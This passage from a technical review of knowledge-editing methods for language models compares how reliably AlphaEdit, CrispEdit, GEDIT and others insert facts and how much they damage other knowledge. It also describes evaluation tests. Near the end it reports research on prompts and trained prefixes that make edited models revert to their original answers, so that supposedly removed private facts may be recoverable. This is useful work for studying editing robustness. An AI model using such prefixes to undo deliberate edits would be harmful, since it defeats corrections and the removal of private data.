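They made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had a language model judge the answers the edited model generated. The table gives edit success with and without a question-answering context around the prompt. Adam-NSCL fine-tunes with a projection that, like AlphaEdit's, depends only on the keys.

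| Method | Success with context | Success without | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.2 | 0.3 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.3 | 1.6 | 67.4 | 18.0 |
| Adam-NSCL | 19.1 | 1.7 | 68.6 | 16.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 |
| CrispEdit, all edits together | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| CrispEdit, edits in sequence | 66.5 | 39.1 | 67.9 | 73.0 |

CrispEdit preserved general abilities far better than AlphaEdit. When CrispEdit trained on all the edits together, more of its edits succeeded with context than AlphaEdit's, but fewer succeeded without it. When CrispEdit received the edits in sequence, as AlphaEdit did, AlphaEdit had the higher success rate both with and without context. The comparison has no locality score, so it's unclear how well either method preserved facts about similar subjects.

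These results are compatible with the finding of Yang and colleagues, who removed the projection from a method that still had a norm penalty. CrispEdit has no such penalty, so it relies on its projection for protection. The poor result for Adam-NSCL suggests that blocking directions based only on how much the keys use them offers little protection when nothing limits the norm.

### A protected core and a penalty for each edit

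GEDIT, a geometry-aware regularisation method by Liu and colleagues, combines a projection with a weighted penalty. The projection blocks changes along the strongest key directions, using as many as are needed to account for a chosen share of the keys' variance, such as 85%. In the remaining directions, the penalty is heavier where ordinary keys are larger or vary more.

The method also adjusts the penalty's strength for each edit. Liu and colleagues show that a single edit makes a share E/(1 + E) of the needed change. In AlphaEdit, E is ‖Pk*‖²/λ. With λ = 1, an edit with ‖Pk*‖² = 4 makes 80% of the needed change, while an edit with ‖Pk*‖² = 0.25 makes only 20%. Setting λ to 2 for the first edit and 0.125 for the second would give both an E of 2, so each would make two-thirds of its needed change. The formula is not exact for batches, because the edits in a batch can conflict.

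Liu and colleagues tested the two parts separately by adding each to other editors and making 10,000 CounterFact edits. On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit alone ended with edit success and locality both at zero. Adding the protected core raised these to 77.8% and 10.1%. With only the adaptive penalty, AlphaEdit still collapsed, but after about 5,000 edits instead of 2,000. On GPT-J, where AlphaEdit had not collapsed, the core raised edit success from 83.7% to 85.4% and locality from 3.6% to 4.2%, still far below the unedited model's 14.3%. The locality scores are low partly because the correct answer must be the model's top prediction.

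The choice of directions may therefore matter more over 10,000 edits than in Yang and colleagues' much shorter runs. But adding the core also introduces the weighted penalty on the remaining directions, so some of the gain may come from that penalty rather than the projection.

GEDIT's results also cast doubt on whether the average disturbance of sampled keys is a good measure of damage. At some stages, GEDIT disturbed those keys more than a competing editor did, yet had better locality. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GEDIT fully protecting the core directions.

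### Data and running time

| Method | Sample text | Time per 100 edits |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 100,000 Wikipedia samples | 196 seconds |
| FisherEdit | 1,000 MMLU questions | 213 seconds |
| CrispEdit | Wikipedia samples | 7 seconds together, 69 in sequence |
| GEDIT | 10 million keys from Wikipedia text | about 430 seconds, one edit at a time |

The times come from different graphics cards and batch sizes, so they are only roughly comparable. Preparation can take much longer than the edits. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it took 10.8 hours for AlphaEdit and 17.7 minutes for FisherEdit. CrispEdit's times exclude the time needed to compute the curvature.

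Small samples can be enough. CrispEdit still preserved general abilities well with 100 samples, and reducing FisherEdit's sample from 1,000 questions to 50 lowered its average score only from 88.7 to 87.9.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *MuEdit* that when a method blocks directions completely, an edit that must protect several domains can use only the directions that all of them leave open. If two domains each use 5,000 of 14,336 key directions, either one alone leaves 9,336 open, but together they may leave only 4,336. A weighted penalty such as FisherEdit's never blocks a direction completely, though it weakens edits in heavily protected directions.

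## Testing an edit for side effects

Only tests on the edited model can show what an update changed, whatever limits the editor put on it. Each test should also run on the unedited model, with the same prompts and scoring code, because most scores mean little without that comparison.

### Seven tests, in order

The list starts with the tests closest to the edit, which also take the least effort to run. The example is again the edit that moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow.

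1. The edited prompt. The model should complete "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" with "Glasgow". This test comes first because an edit that does nothing passes every test of side effects. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, made 1,000 edits with GRACE, a method that keeps its corrections in an external codebook. The models preserved every unrelated answer but got only about 2% of the edited questions right.

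2. Rewordings. These catch an edit that works for only one form of words. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, gave each edit a learned gate that switches it on for some inputs and off for others. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, more than 95% of the edits succeeded and at least 98% of unrelated answers stayed the same. But only 22 to 47% of rewordings produced the new answer.

3. Other facts about the same subject, such as the year Gazi University was founded. The key at the last token of the name is nearly the same here as in the edited prompt, so almost the whole change reaches this answer too. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects and can't reveal this. After about 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues, who developed FisherEdit, measured a locality of 72.8% on CounterFact but only 33.4% on RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests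 other facts about the edited subject. The two benchmarks also insert different facts, which may explain part of the gap.

4. Similar subjects, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. This test catches an edit that spreads through key directions many subjects share. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings*, measured how much of AlphaEdit's effect came from such directions in the first edited layer of Llama-3-8B. The share was 46% on the edited prompts and 81% on the neighbourhood prompts.

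5. Consequences of the new fact. The model should now place the university in the United Kingdom. A model can pass the first four tests and still contradict itself here. These prompts need a list of their own, because the country has to change while the founding year has to stay. An evaluator who mixes the two lists will count correct consequences as damage.

6. General tasks. Prompts about facts say little about reading, reasoning or safe behaviour. Suresh and Hariharan made 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3-8B, and its F1 score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound unsafe, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. The unedited model must do well on a task for the test to work. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL hardly changed on the commonsense test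 HellaSwag, but they had scored poorly from the start.

7. Ordinary text. Comparing next-token predictions before and after the edit can detect drift before it changes any answer. The usual summary is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. With FisherEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. KL divergence from the original model is more sensitive, because perplexity depends only on the token that actually comes next, and gains on some tokens can hide losses on others.

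It also helps to read some of the edited model's output. Although Suresh and Hariharan's scores matched those published for AlphaEdit, their edited models produced incoherent text. This was probably due in part to a fault in the code that generated the text. Replacing that code seemed to repair the unedited models' output, but the edited models' output remained incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or another fault was responsible.

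In a long run of edits, the tests should be repeated at intervals and should include the earliest edits. When Yang, Sun and colleagues used MEMIT to insert five batches of 20 facts into Llama-3-8B, success on the first batch fell sharply as later batches were added. Intermediate tests can also expose problems in the evaluation. In Suresh and Hariharan's run on GPT-J, edit success was 99.8% after 2,000 edits, 48.3% after 5,000 and 97.8% after 10,000. Testing only at the beginning and the end would have missed the drop. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the model really recovered.

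### When success and locality add up to 100

One check on CounterFact scores takes only a sum. Let S be edit success and L locality, both in per cent. The model prefers the new answer to the old one on S% of the edited prompts and on (100 − L)% of the neighbourhood prompts. The difference between these two rates is

S − (100 − L) = S + L − 100.

If S and L add up to 100, the model prefers "Glasgow" as often for other organisations in Ankara as for Gazi University, so the edits have not separated the target from its neighbours.

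| Llama-3-8B after | Source | Success | Locality | Sum − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edits | Fang and colleagues | 7.9 | 89.5 | −2.7 |
| 1,000 edits, RECT | Yang and colleagues | 33.9 | 70.1 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 edits, PRUNE | Yang and colleagues | 35.5 | 67.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit | Yang and colleagues | 99.8 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit | Suresh and Hariharan | 99.3 | 69.0 | 68.2 |
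| 5,000 edits, AlphaEdit | Suresh and Hariharan | 49.0 | 49.5 | −1.5 |

With RECT, the model preferred the new answer on 33.9% of the edited prompts and 30.0% of the neighbouring prompts. With PRUNE, the rates were 35.5% and 32.1%. Chance can shift the difference by three or four points in a test of this size, so neither method clearly separated the edited prompts from their neighbours. AlphaEdit did separate them clearly, with rates of 99.8% and 26.8%.

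The check shows why a locality of 70% is worse than it might look on its own. But it doesn't distinguish an edit that failed from one that damaged the model. The unedited model's scores add up to nearly 100 because it has learned none of the new facts. AlphaEdit's scores after 5,000 edits also add up to nearly 100, but because the model's choice between the two answers is now almost random.

Interpreting the RECT result requires the unedited model's scores in the same test. If they were 8 and 89, editing made the model prefer the wrong answer on another 19% or so of the neighbours, which is serious damage. If they were 34 and 70, the edits had no effect. The FisherEdit paper doesn't report these scores, and the unedited scores in the table come from a different set-up. FisherEdit's tests used an instruction-tuned model and put every prompt into its chat format, which can change how probable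 each answer is.

Two of their other results suggest damage, though neither is conclusive. GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged, scored 21.8 and 78.1 on the same model, so the unedited scores may be closer to those than to RECT's. RECT and PRUNE also raised perplexity on ordinary text more than FisherEdit did.

The low scores may also reflect the set-up more than the methods. Of the twelve older editors in that comparison, all but AlphaEdit had sums within seven points of 100. The same methods did much better on Llama-3-8B in other studies. Fang and colleagues measured 66.1 and 61.4 for RECT after 2,000 edits. Park and colleagues measured 94.0 and 73.9 for RECT after 1,000 edits, and 76.5 and 59.7 for PRUNE. They tested only facts the model already knew, so their unedited model scored 0 and 100 by construction.

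Two smaller models show how much the baseline matters. Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to each:

| Model | Before: success / locality | After: success / locality |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 12.8 / 86.1 | 45.3 / 55.2 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 46.4 / 54.5 | 48.9 / 49.7 |

The final scores are similar, but the test shows a clear loss of knowledge only in Gemma. Phi-3 scored close to chance before the first edit, so the test could not have detected much damage. The evaluator should check the test for faults before attributing Phi-3's final score to the edits.

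### How standard scoring flatters an edit

The two-answer comparison leaves out every other answer the model might give. Park and colleagues scored the same 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on Llama-3-8B in two ways. Locality was 72.7% when the old answer only had to be more probable than the new one, but 31.0% when it had to be the model's top prediction. So on roughly 42% of the neighbourhood prompts, the old answer was more probable than the new one but less probable than some other answer. Li and colleagues required the generated text to stay the same and found a similar locality of 32.5% after 839 edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

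The usual scoring can also overstate how often edits succeed. Yang, Sun and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering benchmarks, and edited models to correct their wrong answers. They made each edit in a fresh copy of the model, so earlier edits could not affect the result. Across six editing methods and three models, average success was 95.6% under the usual scoring and 38.9% under a more realistic procedure. Success also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so harder questions in QAEdit cannot be the main explanation for the drop.

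They then varied the parts of the scoring on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8B. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator feeds in the right answer, token by token, and gives partial credit | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Model continues from its own output | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 |
| A second model judges the whole answer | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 |
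| Answer continues until the model stops | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 |
| A task instruction precedes the question | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Feeding in the right answer (teacher forcing) inflated these scores by less than 4 points, but by 8 to 14 points when the prompt included a task instruction.

By far the largest drop came from letting the model keep generating text after its answer. The usual scoring cuts the output at the length of the right answer, so it ignores whatever follows. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics, then kept repeating his name. Another gave the right date for April Fools' Day but wrongly added that it ends at noon on April 2nd.

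Repeating the correct name is a less serious failure than giving a wrong one, since the model has at least learned the fact. The 38.9% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often an edit produces a usable answer, but it understates how often the model learns the fact. Reporting accuracy for both the first complete answer and the whole output would show the two rates separately.

Realistic scoring makes less difference once the edits have failed. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME's success on Llama-3-8B was 3.4% under the usual scoring and 0.1% under the realistic one, and MEMIT scored zero under both. MEMIT did best when it inserted all 1,000 facts in one batch, but no method at any batch size reached 30% on Llama-3-8B under realistic scoring.

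### When the old answer comes back

An edit can also work on ordinary prompts but fail when the surrounding text mentions the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In their example, an edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and the model correctly completes a sentence naming the president when there is no other context. When the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before that sentence, the model goes back to Biden.

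The experiment tested three kinds of prefix on Llama-3-8B-Instruct: the old answer's Wikipedia summary, the old answer repeated, and a question like the one about Biden. The table shows how often the model then gave the old answer. Without a prefix, edit success was 100% for all four methods.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
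| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

These figures do not measure how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases where they had already seen the effect. The passage itself may also cause some of the effect, since a passage about Ankara makes any model more likely to write "Ankara". A useful control would be to give the unedited model a passage about Glasgow and count how often it wrongly answers "Glasgow".

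However, the researchers found that with the prefix in place, attention blocks in later layers carried the old answer to the position where the model makes its prediction. An edit to W in an earlier layer does not change those blocks, so tightening the limits on that edit is unlikely to help. A smaller update may well be easier to override.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, searched for such prompts automatically. They trained one short prefix, made of 16 input vectors, to restore the original answers for 1,000 edited facts, and then tested it on 1,000 others. Across three models and five editors, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT and PRUNE, the prefix restored the original top prediction for 80% of the second set. A prefix made of text restored 49%.

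An ordinary user is unlikely to find a prefix like this by chance, because the training used the original model's predictions. For a routine correction, a few prompts that mention the old answer are probably enough. Someone who edits a model to remove private information has more reason to worry, because the information may still be recoverable.

### Finding out which limit did the work

If an edit with several limits passes these tests, the editor may still want to know which limits were necessary. The basic experiment has four versions of the same method:

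1. no limits,
2. a rank limit,
3. rank and sparsity limits,
4. rank, sparsity and norm limits.

All four versions should use the same facts, layers and training text, but each needs its own learning rate and number of steps. Otherwise the settings may favour one of them.

Edits with and without a norm bound have to be compared at equal edit success. Suppose the unbounded edit reaches 99% success and 60% locality, and the bounded one reaches 90% and 70%. The bound may have protected other facts, or it may only have weakened the edit. To find out, a researcher can stop the unbounded training earlier, when its success is also 90%. If its locality is 70% at that point, the bound gave no more protection than a weaker edit would. If it is 63%, the bound accounts for the remaining seven points. The comparison should also include generalisation.

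Testing limits by adding them in only one order can mislead. SUIT adds two restrictions to AlphaEdit's calculation. One removes from the key the directions that many subjects share, and the other confines the change in the output to two directions. Park and colleagues, who developed SUIT, tested each restriction separately on 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, scoring an answer as correct only if it was the model's top prediction.

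| Restriction | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (AlphaEdit) | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| Output only | 99.7 | 83.8 | 44.6 |
| Key only | 96.4 | 77.9 | 74.7 |
| Both (SUIT) | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |

Adding the output restriction first raises locality by 13.6 points, but adding it second lowers locality by half a point. In the full method, it mainly improves generalisation, from 77.9% to 90.3%.

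Testing every combination of three limits takes eight runs. A smaller plan takes six, the four versions above plus one that drops only the rank limit and one that drops only the sparsity limit. Version 3 already shows what happens without the norm bound, a run that is missing for RoseLoRA.

The editor should also record the norm of every update. Comparing the pruned update with the unpruned one scaled down to the same norm shows whether sparsity itself helped.

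Removing parts of a finished method can show that a plausible part does very little. Li and colleagues did this with 256 CounterFact edits, keeping the data and the layer the same. Edit success fell by 24.8 points and locality by 96.5 when they removed the step that sets each gate's threshold, but no score changed by more than half a point when they removed the term meant to hold other outputs steady.

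Confirming a small difference between two versions of an editing method takes repeated runs. Across the three shuffled runs of FisherEdit and AlphaEdit, the standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.3 points for locality and about 0.7 for generalisation, so a one-point gain in generalisation from a single run could easily be noise. Giving both versions the same edits in the same order makes the comparison more precise.

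### From symptoms to settings

When a rewording fails, the editor can check whether the change reached it. With k as the key for the reworded prompt and r as the change the edit needs, the share that arrives is

(ΔWk · r) / ‖r‖².

A share of 0.1 means the update barely responds to this wording, so the key needs work. If the share is 0.9 and the answer is still wrong, the key is fine and the target output probably needs work. In a test of ALOE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gates opened to 0.86 on average for the original prompts but only 0.06 for rewordings, so most of the failures on rewordings came from the key.

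The last column of the table lists what to try first. Several causes can produce the same symptom, so it is best to change one setting at a time and repeat all seven tests after each change.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Setting to change |
|---|---|---|
| The old answer remains and neighbours are unchanged | The norm bound is too tight, pruning removed entries the edit needs, or rounding erased the update | Loosen the bound or keep more entries; store the edited matrix with 32-bit numbers |
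| The edited prompt works but rewordings fail | The update fits the key of one wording | Average the key over more contexts, or train on rewordings |
| Other facts about the subject change | The new target output overwrites the subject's other properties | Strengthen the KL penalty in the target search, or stop the search earlier |
| Similar subjects take the new answer | The update acts on key directions that many subjects share | Protect those directions, then tighten the norm bound |
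| Success and locality add up to about 100 and match the unedited scores | The edit had no effect | Check that the software saved the update, then loosen the limits |
| Success and locality are both near 50, but were not before editing | Accumulated edits have damaged the model | Return to an earlier copy; strengthen the norm penalty or fix the length of the targets |
| The new fact's consequences do not follow | The edit changed a single association | Add the consequences to the training text or edit them too |
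| General tasks suffer while locality holds | The sample of protected text does not cover those tasks | Add text from those tasks to the sample |
| Perplexity rises steadily as edits accumulate | The edited matrices are growing | Limit the total distance from the original weights |
| The right answer comes first, then repetition or false claims | The training text ends with the answer and never teaches the model to stop | Include the end of the answer in the training text |
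| The old answer returns when the prompt mentions it | Later attention blocks still supply the old fact | Train on such prompts, or edit later layers as well |
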